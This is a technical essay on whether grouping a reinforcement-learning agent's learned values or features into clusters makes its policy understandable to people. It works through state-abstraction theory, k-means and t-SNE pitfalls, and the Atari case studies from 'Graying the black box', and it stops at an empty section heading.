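# Does Grouping a Learned Value Function into Concepts Make a Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Policy Understandable to People?

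## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots and to fine-tune language models. The rule the agent learns to follow is usually stored in a neural network, so people can't read it directly. Some researchers try to solve this problem by using something the agent has learned to sort the situations it meets into a few groups, which they present to people as the agent's "concepts", "skills" or "abstract states". They often say that this makes the agent's behaviour interpretable. Whether it does depends on both the agent and the people trying to understand it.

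### A small agent and its values

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of seven squares, numbered 1 to 7, with a coin on square 4. The agent starts on any other square and moves one square left or right at each step. Stepping onto the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the game; every other step earns nothing. The square where the agent stands is the *state*, and the move is the *action*. The *policy*, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A good policy here is to walk towards the coin, moving right from squares 1, 2 and 3 and left from squares 5, 6 and 7.

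Most agents count a reward for less the later it arrives. The *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less: a reward that comes t steps later counts for γ^t of its face value. The *state value*, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent expects from state s if it follows its policy. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that comes to this when written out term by term:

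$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the agent's next step from s, r₁ the reward for the step after that, and so on, and the 𝔼 takes an average over whatever chance there is in the game. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the same total when the agent first takes action a, whatever its policy recommends, and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

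Here r₀ is the reward for taking action a, s′ is the state it leads to, and V is 0 once the game ends.

If the first action happens to be the one the policy would choose, the two values agree: V(s) = Q(s, π(s)).

With γ at 0.9, V is 1 on squares 3 and 5, 0.9 on squares 2 and 6, and 0.81 on squares 1 and 7. On square 2, Q is 0.9 for moving right. It is lower for moving left, 0.9 × 0.81 or about 0.73, because the agent would then have to walk back. An agent that has learned Q can get a policy from it by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

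Values have the same meaning in real games. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is a coin at the end of the level, V is the chance of finishing the level, discounted for the time it takes. *Understanding RL Vision* describes an agent for this game with a discount of 0.999 per step.

### Why nobody can simply read the network

A six-line table fully describes the corridor agent. An Atari agent like those that Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) study in *ReShap* takes in four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers per state, and no table could list all the combinations. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a neural network is usually used to approximate the values or the policy instead, but people then need some further step before they can understand the agent.

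Anyone with access to the network can still feed it a state and get back an action or a value, but the answer covers only that state. As Topin and Veloso point out, the operator learns neither what the action will lead to nor what the agent will do next. Looking inside the network gives more unlabelled numbers. A DQN (deep Q-network, a well-known design for playing Atari games) reduces each state to 512 of them. Some networks do contain recognisable parts. The CoinRun study found features that respond to coins, enemies and buzzsaws, nearly all in the third of five convolutional layers, but the higher-level features seemed to mix objects in combinations that were "hard to decipher".

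### Clusters, abstract states and concepts

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Vector Quantized Encoding*, observe that people often combine similar situations into categories and reason about the categories, so they cluster an agent's features to make it more interpretable. Milani and colleagues also see a practical advantage, since a person then has to understand only the measure of similarity and the summary built on it. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that models "ensure interpretability" by mapping states to human-understandable concepts and the concepts to actions. This is reasonable if people chose the concepts beforehand, but if an algorithm found them, it still has to be shown that people can understand them.

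A *cluster* is a set of states that an algorithm has grouped because they are alike by some measure. An *abstract state* is a cluster treated as a single state in a simplified picture of the policy. For example, the nodes of Topin and Veloso's abstract policy graph are abstract states, and the graph shows how the agent moves between them. A *state abstraction* is the mapping from the original states to the abstract states. A *concept* here is a cluster or feature that a person can name and recognise in new states.

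Any clustering algorithm produces clusters, and treating them as abstract states is a modelling choice. Calling them concepts implies that people would find them meaningful. *Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, describes the groups its method found for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, as an extended leg, a flexed leg, jumping and landing. These labels are plausible, but only a test with people outside the project could show whether others would come up with the same ones.

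### Four things that researchers group

The same claim covers groupings of quite different material.

| What the algorithm compares | Two states share a cluster when | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Values, V(s) or Q(s,a) | the agent expects similar reward from both | the learned value function |
| Actions | the agent does the same thing in both | a record of behaviour |
| Hidden features | the network's internal numbers are close | access to the inside of the network |
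| Attributions | the same inputs mattered to a similar degree | the policy and a method for scoring inputs |

Topin and Veloso first separate states by action, then group them by value. They chose V partly because a trained agent usually already has it, and partly on the intuition that states with similar values lead to similar rewards, so the agent probably treats them alike. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also groups states by value, sorting their Q-values into fixed-width buckets, but it does so to find faults in the agent, so nobody has to understand the buckets. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) builds clusters around states the agent encountered and assigns one action to each cluster.

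*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) clusters hidden features. It compresses the network's description of each state to two numbers and clusters those while the agent is still training. Other methods cluster attributions, which score each input's effect on the policy's output. A common kind of attribution, the Shapley value, is the average change in the output when an input is added, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) computes a list of these values for every state and clusters the lists.

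Grouping the same agent by value or by action produces different groups. In the corridor, grouping by value pairs the squares that are equally far from the coin: 3 with 5, 2 with 6, and 1 with 7. Grouping by action separates the left side from the right. Both groupings are tidy and easy to name.

### What k-means does, and what it cannot report

Several of these methods use k-means, one of the simplest clustering algorithms. The analyst describes each state by a list of numbers, x, and picks the number of clusters, k. The algorithm then looks for the k clusters that make this sum as small as possible:

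$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_i}\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2$$

Here C_i is the i-th cluster and μ_i is its centre, the average of its members. The algorithm assigns every state to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of the states assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, ran a version of this on Atari agents. They described each state by two coordinates on a flattened map of the network's activity and by the network's estimate of value.

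When the corridor's six values are split into two clusters, the result depends on where the centres start. If they start at 0.81 and 1, squares 3 and 5 form one cluster and the other four squares form the second. If they start at 0.81 and 0.9, squares 1 and 7 form one cluster and squares 2, 3, 5 and 6 form the second. Further iterations change neither result, so squares 2 and 6 are "far from the coin" in the first run and "near the coin" in the second. Analysts usually guard against bad starts by trying many and keeping the result with the lowest sum, which here is the first (0.0081 against 0.0100).

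K-means assigns every state to its nearest centre, so it returns k groups even when the data contain no clusters. Running it from more starting points does not fix this. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k is four, the algorithm will cut near 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, although there are no gaps in the values at those points. The analyst also chooses k. Baram and colleagues searched between 15 and 25 clusters because larger models were too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simplistic. The SILVER method sets k to the number of available actions. Both rules are sensible, but neither is evidence that the agent distinguishes that many kinds of situation.

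Baram and colleagues compared their chosen model with 10,000 models built from random clusters, none of which scored better on any criterion. This shows that their clusters are less arbitrary than random labels, but it is a weak test because the four slices of evenly spread values would also be far more compact than random groups. The researchers describe the skills they found as "impaired by the artifacts of the clustering method used".

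There is some reason to think the worry is real for hidden features. When Zhang and colleagues drew a map of an ordinary CoinRun agent's features with t-SNE, a method for flattening many dimensions into a picture, the states spread out without clear clusters. Clear ones appeared in an agent trained with their clustering module. K-means would have divided up the ordinary agent all the same. (A t-SNE map can change a good deal with the random seed, so a map without visible clusters is weak evidence too.)

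### Three questions inside one word

"Interpretable to people" bundles together three things that researchers can test separately.

For some groupings, a mathematical proof can show whether the grouping matches what the agent does. Another way to check is to measure *fidelity*, the share of the agent's actions that the simplified picture predicts correctly. Suppose the picture of the corridor agent allows one action per cluster. Grouping the squares by action then gives a fidelity of 100 per cent. Grouping them into the three pairs that share a value gives 50 per cent, because the agent goes right from one square in each pair and left from the other.

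High fidelity doesn't show whether the network uses the groups to choose its actions, because two different procedures can produce the same actions. To test this, researchers have to change the concept, or the feature behind it, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Understanding RL Vision* did this by editing the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws and then counting what it crashed into.

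None of this involves people reading the explanation. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the evidence that abstract policy graphs are interpretable was computational, showing that the explanation grew linearly while the number of states grew exponentially. The size of a diagram does not show that anyone has understood it, although a small one is surely easier to take in than an enormous one.

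*Can people recognise and name the groups?* The direct test is to show people examples from each group, ask what the examples have in common, and see whether they agree and can place new states. Inspection by the researchers is weaker evidence, since they know the game and what they hope to find. Researchers can also disagree widely. In the CoinRun study, two researchers judged the same features. For one network trained on only 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. For the matching network trained on 100,000 levels, the figures were 91.25 and 70 per cent. These were single features, not clusters of states, but the judgement is of the same kind. Viewers' ratings add judges beyond the researchers, but they measure only whether a group seems to make sense.

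To find out whether people can predict or judge the agent better with the grouping than without it, researchers need a prediction test, in which people use the explanation to say what the agent will do and the researchers score their answers. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) gives an example set in a small grid world, where the agent controls a soldier who protects villagers from skeletons. A participant studies the explanation, sees a new scene and picks the soldier's next move. The right answer is north, towards a villager under threat. In other versions, the participant identifies the agent's goal or the change to the scene that would alter its action.

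Gyevnar and Towers also list the weaknesses of testing whether people can predict the agent's next action. That action can be easy to guess, and an agent that takes thousands of actions may follow a strategy that no single action reveals. Because people can guess, the test needs a comparison group that gets no explanation. Most people would predict that the corridor agent walks to the coin without seeing a cluster. Asking participants whether they feel they understand does not solve these problems, because, as Milani and colleagues insist, people can believe an explanation is useful when it isn't.

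An experiment from outside reinforcement learning shows how much these answers can differ. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated classifier would label curves. A heatmap over each curve was meant to mark the part that decided the label. For some participants the highlight was fully correct, and for others it overlapped the true region by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. People with fully correct heatmaps averaged 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but they split into two groups, one accurate and one near chance. At 70 per cent overlap the average was 54 per cent.

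Only 14 of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps could name the pattern that separated the classes, and some participants predicted well while describing the wrong pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. A curve with a heatmap is very different from a game-playing agent, so the percentages do not transfer. Still, the experiment makes it unsafe to assume that people understand an explanation because it is correct, or to judge whether they can predict by whether they can name the pattern.

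Most papers on explainable reinforcement learning do not test their explanations with people. Milani and colleagues counted user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed in 2022, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted them in 55 of 238, about a quarter in both surveys. These counts cover every kind of explanation, including groupings. Gyevnar and Towers report that researchers who do recruit participants commonly only ask them how good the explanation seemed. *BXRL* (2026) repeats their call for objective measures and rigorous user studies before anyone claims that an explanation is useful.

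## Theory: what grouping by value keeps and what it loses

Researchers studied state abstraction well before anyone used it to explain a trained agent. They used it to shrink large problems so that a program could plan or learn faster, and they worked out mathematically which groupings are safe for that purpose. Their results help to show whether a grouping accurately describes an agent. They also pose a problem for explanations based on V, because two states with the same value can call for opposite actions.

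### From the same dynamics to the same best action

The theory describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states and actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) combines earlier proposals for merging states in a single framework of five rules, ordered from strict to loose. Their companion paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarises what each rule preserves.

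| Rule | Two states merge if they share | Planning over the groups | Q-learning over the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | the reward for each action and its chances of leading to each group | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
| Same Q, every policy | the Q-values of all actions, under every policy | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
| Same Q, best policy | the Q-values of all actions, under the best policy | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
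| Same action and value | the best action and its Q-value | finds a best policy | may never settle, but its preferred actions are still the best ones |
| Same action | the best action | can end in a worse policy | can end in a worse policy |

Planning means working out a policy from a full description of the task. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, works without this description and corrects its estimates of Q after every step the agent takes. Two states that satisfy one rule in the table also satisfy the rules below it, so the groups never get smaller further down the table.

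The same-action rule groups states that share a best action. Copying the trained agent's action onto each group therefore reproduces the agent's policy exactly, but planning over the groups can produce a worse one. Suppose an agent in a hallway can take door A, which gives no reward and leads to a room worth 10, or door B, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to a room worth 5. With γ at 0.9, door A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and door B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the best action in both rooms is to go left, the same-action rule merges the rooms. Both doors then lead to the same group, so a planner chooses door B for its extra reward of 1 and loses 3.5 in value.

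A person reading a diagram of the merged states would have the same difficulty. The diagram would correctly show that the agent takes door A and then goes left, but it would give no reason to prefer door A and one reason to prefer door B.

Walsh and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid world. Besides its position, given by X and Y, the agent has a colour and a counter, each with d possible settings. Two of its four actions only change the colour or the counter. Changing the counter always reduces reward by 1, so the counter never matters. Changing the colour reduces reward more for some colours than for others, so the same-Q rule keeps colour, although the best policy never depends on it. The same-action-and-value rule drops colour and keeps X and Y. The same-action rule compresses the most, keeping only X, but planning with X alone gives a worse policy.

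A small set of groups is not necessarily a good one. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018), which studies merging actions as well as states, makes the general point that without a limit on the loss, an agent that relies on a coarse grouping can end up "arbitrarily worse off".

The colour example also shows why the mathematically safer rule does not always give the better explanation. Under the same-Q rule, a person would have to study d versions of every square that differ only in the penalty for a pointless action.

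The same-action rule comes from work by Jong and Stone on "policy irrelevance", the idea that an agent can ignore a feature of the state if its best action never depends on it. They also note that discovering this kind of structure is harder than learning a policy. This is less of an obstacle for someone who wants to explain an agent than for someone who wants to train one, since the agent has already learned its policy, and often its values too.

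Every rule except same-action merges only states with equal values V, but equal values alone are not enough for any of the five rules to merge two states. Requiring a shared best action as well as equal values gives the same-action-and-value rule. Topin and Veloso's method comes close to this rule because it splits states by action before using value.

### Four states, grouped in different ways

An example with four states and two actions, left and right, shows what each choice costs.

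| State | Q(left) | Q(right) | V | Best action | Cost of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | left | 6 |
| s2 | 4 | 10 | 10 | right | 6 |
| s3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | left | 3 |
| s4 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 | left | 0.2 |

Grouping by V puts s1, s2 and s4 together and leaves s3 alone. To choose a single action for the large group, an analyst might average each action's Q-values across its three states. The average is 8 for left and about 7.93 for right, so the analyst would choose left. This is correct in s1 and s4, but in s2 the Q-value of left is 6 lower than that of right.

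The margin is tiny because left is better by 6 in s1 and right is better by 6 in s2, so the two cancel out. The choice for all three states then depends on s4, where it hardly matters. The result also depends on weighting the states equally. If the agent spends 33 per cent of its time in s1, 35 per cent in s2 and 32 per cent in s4, and the analyst weights the average accordingly, the agent goes right in all three. This is no longer a mistake in s2, but it is now worse than going left by 6 in s1 and by 0.2 in s4.

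Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, studied the classical version of this problem, in which a program stores one value for each group. He found benefits in weighting the states by how often a suitable policy visits them in the long run. That is sensible for performance, but no weighting can make one action right for the whole group here, because any single action is wrong in either s1 or s2.

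The same-Q rule avoids the mistake, but it doesn't simplify anything. Suppose two states may merge only if their Q-values differ by at most 1 for every action. Even the closest pair, s1 and s3, differs by 5 for left and 2 for right, so all four states stay separate.

Raising the tolerance to 5.8 makes the grouping ambiguous. State s1 can then merge with s3 or s4, but not both, because the Q-values of s3 and s4 for the action "right" differ by 7.8. The rule doesn't determine which merge to make. Sorting Q-values into fixed-width buckets removes the ambiguity, because states are grouped only when their Q-values fall into the same buckets. But the bucket edges are arbitrary and can separate nearly equal values, such as 4.99 and 5.01 when the edges are at whole numbers.

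Grouping by action puts s1, s3 and s4 under "left" and s2 under "right". These two groups preserve the policy, so a person who learns them can predict every move, but they don't show how much each move matters. Going the wrong way lowers the expected return by 6 in s1 and by 0.2 in s4, so an operator can't use the label "left" to work out where a fault would be dangerous.

If states in a group must also have the same value, s3 is separated, but s1 and s4 stay together because both are worth 10 if the agent goes left. They differ only in the value of the action the agent doesn't take.

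Fidelity also does not measure how serious a mistake is. If the agent visits the four states equally often, the picture based on V has a fidelity of 75 per cent, since it is wrong only in s2. A picture that was wrong only in s4 would also score 75 per cent, but its mistake would reduce the return by 0.2 instead of 6.

### Adding a constant to one state

An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value chooses the same one if all the Q-values in a state go up or down together. For any constant c,

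$$\arg\max_a\,[Q(s,a)+c]=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

where "arg max" means the action with the highest value. The state value, however, changes by exactly c. Adding 5 to both Q-values of s3 turns (5, 2) into (10, 7). The agent still goes left, and going right still costs 3, but V rises from 5 to 10 and s3 joins the cluster of s1, s2 and s4.

A change of this kind can also alter the simplified picture for states whose Q-values stay the same. Subtracting 6 from both Q-values of s1 gives (4, −2). Splitting the four values of V into two clusters now groups s1 with s3 (values 4 and 5) and s2 with s4 (both 10). The average Q-values for s2 and s4 are 7 for left and 9.9 for right, so both states go right in the simplified picture, whereas they went left before the change. The agent's actions are the same as before in all four states.

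The designer of a task can cause such a shift without changing the values of any other state. To add 5 to the values in s3 when γ is 0.9, the designer adds 5 to the reward for every action in s3 and subtracts 4.5 from the reward for every arrival there. The subtraction cancels the discounted bonus (0.9 × 5) in the state before s3, so earlier values don't change. Two agents trained on the two versions of the task could therefore follow identical policies and still produce different value clusters. A state can also end up in a different cluster if a network overestimates every action there by the same amount, even though the network still chooses correctly in that state.

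V is still correct. The first agent does expect less reward from s3 than the second does, and V shows when an agent expects to do well. But value clusters depend partly on something that doesn't affect which action the agent chooses, so an analyst can't infer the structure of a policy from them.

One way round the problem is to compare actions within each state before comparing states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, consider a rule that does this with the Boltzmann distribution, a formula that turns Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

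$$\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

Adding a constant to every Q-value multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the shares don't change. Left gets a share of 0.998 in s1, 0.953 in s3, 0.550 in s4 and 0.002 in s2. With a tolerance of 0.05, s1 and s3 merge and the other two stay separate. This is arguably the best grouping of the four states so far for explaining a policy, because it has one group where the agent should clearly go left, one where it should clearly go right, and one where the choice hardly matters.

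The same paper has a simpler variant that divides each Q-value by the sum of the state's Q-values. By that measure s1 and s3 are identical, since 10/4 = 5/2. Adding 5 to each Q-value in s3 would separate them again, so the variant is still affected by adding a constant.

### Why equal values need not mean equal reasons

A state value is a single total of everything the agent expects to gain, so very different futures can have the same value. In CoinRun, with a discount factor of 0.999 per step and a reward of 1 for the coin, a safe stretch of ground 105 steps from the coin has a value of about 0.90 because of discounting. A spot right beside the coin has about the same value if the agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying on the last jump.

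The agent may well move right in both places, in which case even the rule that requires the same action and value merges them. A person who saw the two scenes together could correctly conclude that the agent rates them equally and acts alike in both, but not that it does so for the same reason, or that the same change, such as removing an enemy, would affect both.

Matching all the Q-values makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out, because each Q-value is also a total. Of the five rules, only the same-model rule requires two states to give the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, so only this rule lets a person say what will happen after each action as well as how good the outcome will be. It is also the strictest rule, so it usually leaves the most groups to learn.

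Even the same-model rule describes only the task. The network can recognise two states by quite different features even when their rewards and consequences are identical, so no theorem about the MDP can show whether the network uses a grouping.

### How much reward an approximate grouping can lose

Exact rules are of little use in most real tasks, since, as Abel and colleagues point out, often no two situations are identical. They therefore allow two states to merge if their Q-values under the best policy, written Q*, differ by at most a tolerance ε for every action:

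$$|Q^*(s_1,a)-Q^*(s_2,a)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every action } a$$

They then build a smaller MDP, in which each group's rewards and transitions are weighted averages over its members, find its best policy, and apply that policy to the original task. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss from any starting state s is limited:

$$V^*(s)-V^{\text{grouped}}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

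Here V* is the value of the state under the best policy, and V^grouped is its value under the policy from the smaller MDP.

The proof has three steps, shown here with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. First, averaging over a group introduces an error of up to ε in the Q-values, and planning ahead over averaged states adds up to γε, then γ²ε, and so on, for a total of at most ε/(1−γ) = 1. Second, the planner may underestimate the best action by this much and overestimate another by the same amount, so the action it chooses may be worse than the best one by up to 2. Third, the agent may make such a mistake at every step, so the total discounted loss is at most 2/(1−γ) = 20.

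An agent that earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 in all. The theorem's limit of 20 on the loss is therefore useless, because the agent has at most 10 to lose. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) say in a revised version of the paper that the bound is meaningless once it reaches the largest possible value. That happens when ε reaches (1−γ)/2, or 0.05 for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.005, even though values can then be as high as 100. Many agents have discount factors at least that close to 1, so the tolerance ε would have to be tiny for the theorem to guarantee anything.

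The bound describes the worst case, and the real loss can be far smaller, so a large bound is not evidence that a grouping is bad. Merging s1 and s3 takes a tolerance of 5, which gives a bound of 1,000, but going left in both states loses no value. Even the planner in the hallway, whose two rooms could have exactly these Q-values, lost only 3.5.

Relaxing the other rules gives weaker guarantees. The revised paper puts the bound for approximately equal models at

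$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,[1+\gamma(|S|-1)]}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

where |S| is the number of states. With only four states and the same γ and ε, this comes to 740. The same-model rule is the strictest of the five when the match is exact, but when it is approximate, small differences in the transition probabilities can add up over many states.

The Boltzmann rule has a bound only under an extra condition, that the sums in the denominator are close for all states in a group. This condition makes the constant matter again. For s1 and s3 the sums are about 22,081 and 156, which pushes the bound above four million. The rule that best describes the four-state policy therefore has practically no guarantee for merging s1 and s3, the most sensible merger.

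In the same-Q theorem, the loss shrinks to zero as ε does. Grouping by V can't have a bound like this, because s1 and s2 have exactly the same V. They merge even at a tolerance of zero, and merging them still loses 6 in one of them.

Later work has applied the same-Q theorem in other settings. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* uses it to choose concepts that separate states needing different actions, and describes a tighter bound as difficult to obtain. It also accounts for a real agent having only estimates of Q. If every estimate is within δ of the truth, the error of the chosen grouping can rise by up to 4δ. At γ = 0.9, estimates accurate to 0.01 could therefore add 8 to the bound on the loss, when the largest possible loss is 10.

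*Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (2024) extends the approach to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The best policy in such a game depends on the opponent, so the bound limits how far the players end up from an equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

### What a guarantee about reward leaves open

All these bounds compare the reward from a simplified policy with the best possible reward. That comparison suits someone who wants to run the simplified policy. Someone who wants to explain an existing agent needs to know whether the simplified policy takes the same actions as the agent, which these bounds don't measure. In s4, the simplified policy could go right when the agent always goes left, and lose only 0.2 in reward. In s2, it could be wrong and lose 6, but still predict nearly all of the agent's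 actions if the agent almost never reaches that state.

The theorems also assume an optimal policy, but trained agents make mistakes. An accurate explanation should show the mistakes an agent makes repeatedly. A grouping built from the true Q* would leave them out and could still have a perfect guarantee.

The formula for the same-Q rule depends only on ε and γ, not on how many groups there are or whether anyone can name them or recognise a new member. If every state is put in its own group, ε is 0 and the loss is guaranteed to be 0, but the grouping does not help a person understand the agent.

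## Researchers' inspection of clusters in trained agents

Theory can't show which groups a particular neural network has learned, so some researchers have looked for them inside trained agents. This work largely begins with *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016), which examined DQNs trained on the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. Zahavy and his colleagues concluded that the networks sort game states into a hierarchy of groups, and that people can understand the policy by studying those groups. Few researchers have done closely similar work. Saulières lists only three papers that visualise a DQN's internal features, two of them by this team.

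### From a network's activity to a map

Zahavy and colleagues let a trained DQN play and recorded 120,000 game states. For each state, they saved the screen image, the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer, and a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the value estimate.

The last hidden layer is a sensible place to look. A DQN computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of these 512 numbers plus a constant. If x₁ and x₂ are the lists for two states and w_a holds the weights for action a, then

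$$|Q(s_1,a)-Q(s_2,a)|\le\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

Two states with nearly identical features therefore have nearly identical estimated Q-values for every action, much as the same-Q rule requires. The reverse doesn't hold, so grouping by features can separate states that grouping by value would merge.

Nobody can look at 512 dimensions, however. The researchers reduced them to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then to two or three with t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, designed this method to keep similar items close together on a map. It starts by turning distances into probabilities. The probability that state i would pick state j as its neighbour is

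$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The algorithm chooses the width σᵢ separately for each state, so that every state has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, typically between 5 and 50. For each pair of states, it averages the probabilities in the two directions. It then places points on the map at random and moves them until their similarities match these averages as closely as possible. The similarity between two points on the map is proportional to 1/(1+d²), where d is the distance between them.

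This second formula falls off much more slowly with distance, which stretches the larger distances on the map. Suppose three states lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a given state, with σᵢ equal to 1. If the map puts the nearest at distance 1, it has to put the others at about 2.8 and 10.4 to reproduce their relative similarities exactly. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the formula partly because, without this stretching, the points crowd into the middle and no gaps form between natural clusters.

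Gaps can also form where there are no natural clusters. Earlier proofs showed that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which all the points are almost equally far apart, yet the map has two clear clusters. In another example, two obvious clusters and one awkwardly placed extra point produce a shapeless blob. A cluster on a t-SNE map is therefore a reason to look at the states in it, but only weak evidence that the network separates them from other states.

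Van der Maaten and Hinton also discuss running the algorithm several times and keeping the best map. They see little harm in it, since the aim is to see structure in the data at hand. This is fair for exploration but riskier when the chosen map is used as evidence about what an agent has learned.

### Tunnels in Breakout

Zahavy and colleagues coloured the map to find out what the states in each region had in common. They coloured it by the network's value estimates, the time in the game, or hand-written features specific to each game. They found the hand-written features "very powerful" but laborious to write. Clicking on a point showed its frame and saliency map.

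In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel up one side so that the ball bounces above the wall, scoring safely. The hand-made features for this game were the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks, and whether there was a tunnel, meaning at least one column clear of bricks.

In three clusters, the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. These clusters differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered them, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished, and its value estimate rose as the remaining bricks disappeared. The agent then moved to a set of clusters in which the ball was above or below the wall. All transitions between the two sets passed through a single point on the map.

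This is good evidence that the clusters are more than an artefact of t-SNE, which was not given the tunnel feature or the order of the frames. It is weaker evidence that the agent has learned a concept of a tunnel, because screens with similar walls look alike and even an untrained network might place them close together.

Zahavy and colleagues answer this worry with a cluster caused by a bug in the emulator, the program that runs the old game. The bug sometimes let the ball through before the tunnel was complete. The resulting states formed a separate cluster, and the agent gave them high values, like those of the other tunnel states. The researchers take this as a sign that the network represents the dynamics of the game as well as the pixels. The high values do suggest that the agent had learned that a ball above the wall brings points, however it got there. The separate cluster is weaker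 evidence, because a ball above an unfinished tunnel also looks different on the screen. A map of the raw frames, or of an untrained network's features, would have helped to show whether the cluster reflected more than this visual difference.

The bug is still a good argument for inspection, since nobody would have thought to write a feature for it in advance. Colouring the map by time exposed another fault. When only a few bricks remained, the agent kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting them.

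### A diver cluster in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers before the oxygen runs out. Surfacing with six divers earns a large bonus. With one to five divers, the submarine only refills its oxygen, and with none it loses a life. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts.

The map separated states with plenty of oxygen from states with little, and states with a diver on board from states without one. However, the agent's value estimates did not rise when it had a diver or could reach one. It never collected more than two divers, and it never explored the bottom of the screen. Labelling a cluster "has a diver" could therefore have led someone to conclude wrongly that the agent had learned the point of the game.

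Zahavy and colleagues also show three frames with a diver within reach. In the first, the saliency map highlights the diver, and the agent shoots at it. In the second, the map highlights both a diver and an enemy. In the third, it doesn't highlight the diver. They conclude that the agent "did not understand the concept of collecting a diver" and sometimes treated divers as enemies.

The states in the diver cluster did have a diver on board, and the agent behaved differently in them. With a diver, it surfaced to refill when its oxygen ran low, whereas without one it rose to just below the surface and kept shooting. "Can surface without losing a life" would therefore describe how the agent uses the distinction better than "has a diver". The second label is equally true, but people who read it may draw on what they know about divers, such as that they are worth collecting, and expect the agent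 to look for more.

The two observations also concern different things on the screen. A diver on board appears as a few pixels in the display, while a diver in the water is a moving figure. A network can respond correctly to one and badly to the other, so a cluster for collected divers is weak evidence that the agent recognises divers it could collect.

The agent might recognise divers perfectly and still ignore them. During training, the DQN algorithm clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so an enemy worth 20 points and a diver worth 50 count the same, and the bonus for six divers is also reduced. Enemies also bring reward immediately, whereas divers bring it only after a long search.

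The frame in which the agent shoots at a diver also has a simpler explanation. An agent that fires most of the time will sometimes fire when a diver is in front of it. To find out whether the agent mistakes divers for enemies, researchers could remove the diver from the frame and see whether the agent still fires. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) recommend such experiments in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain reinforcement-learning agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify.

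### One reading among several

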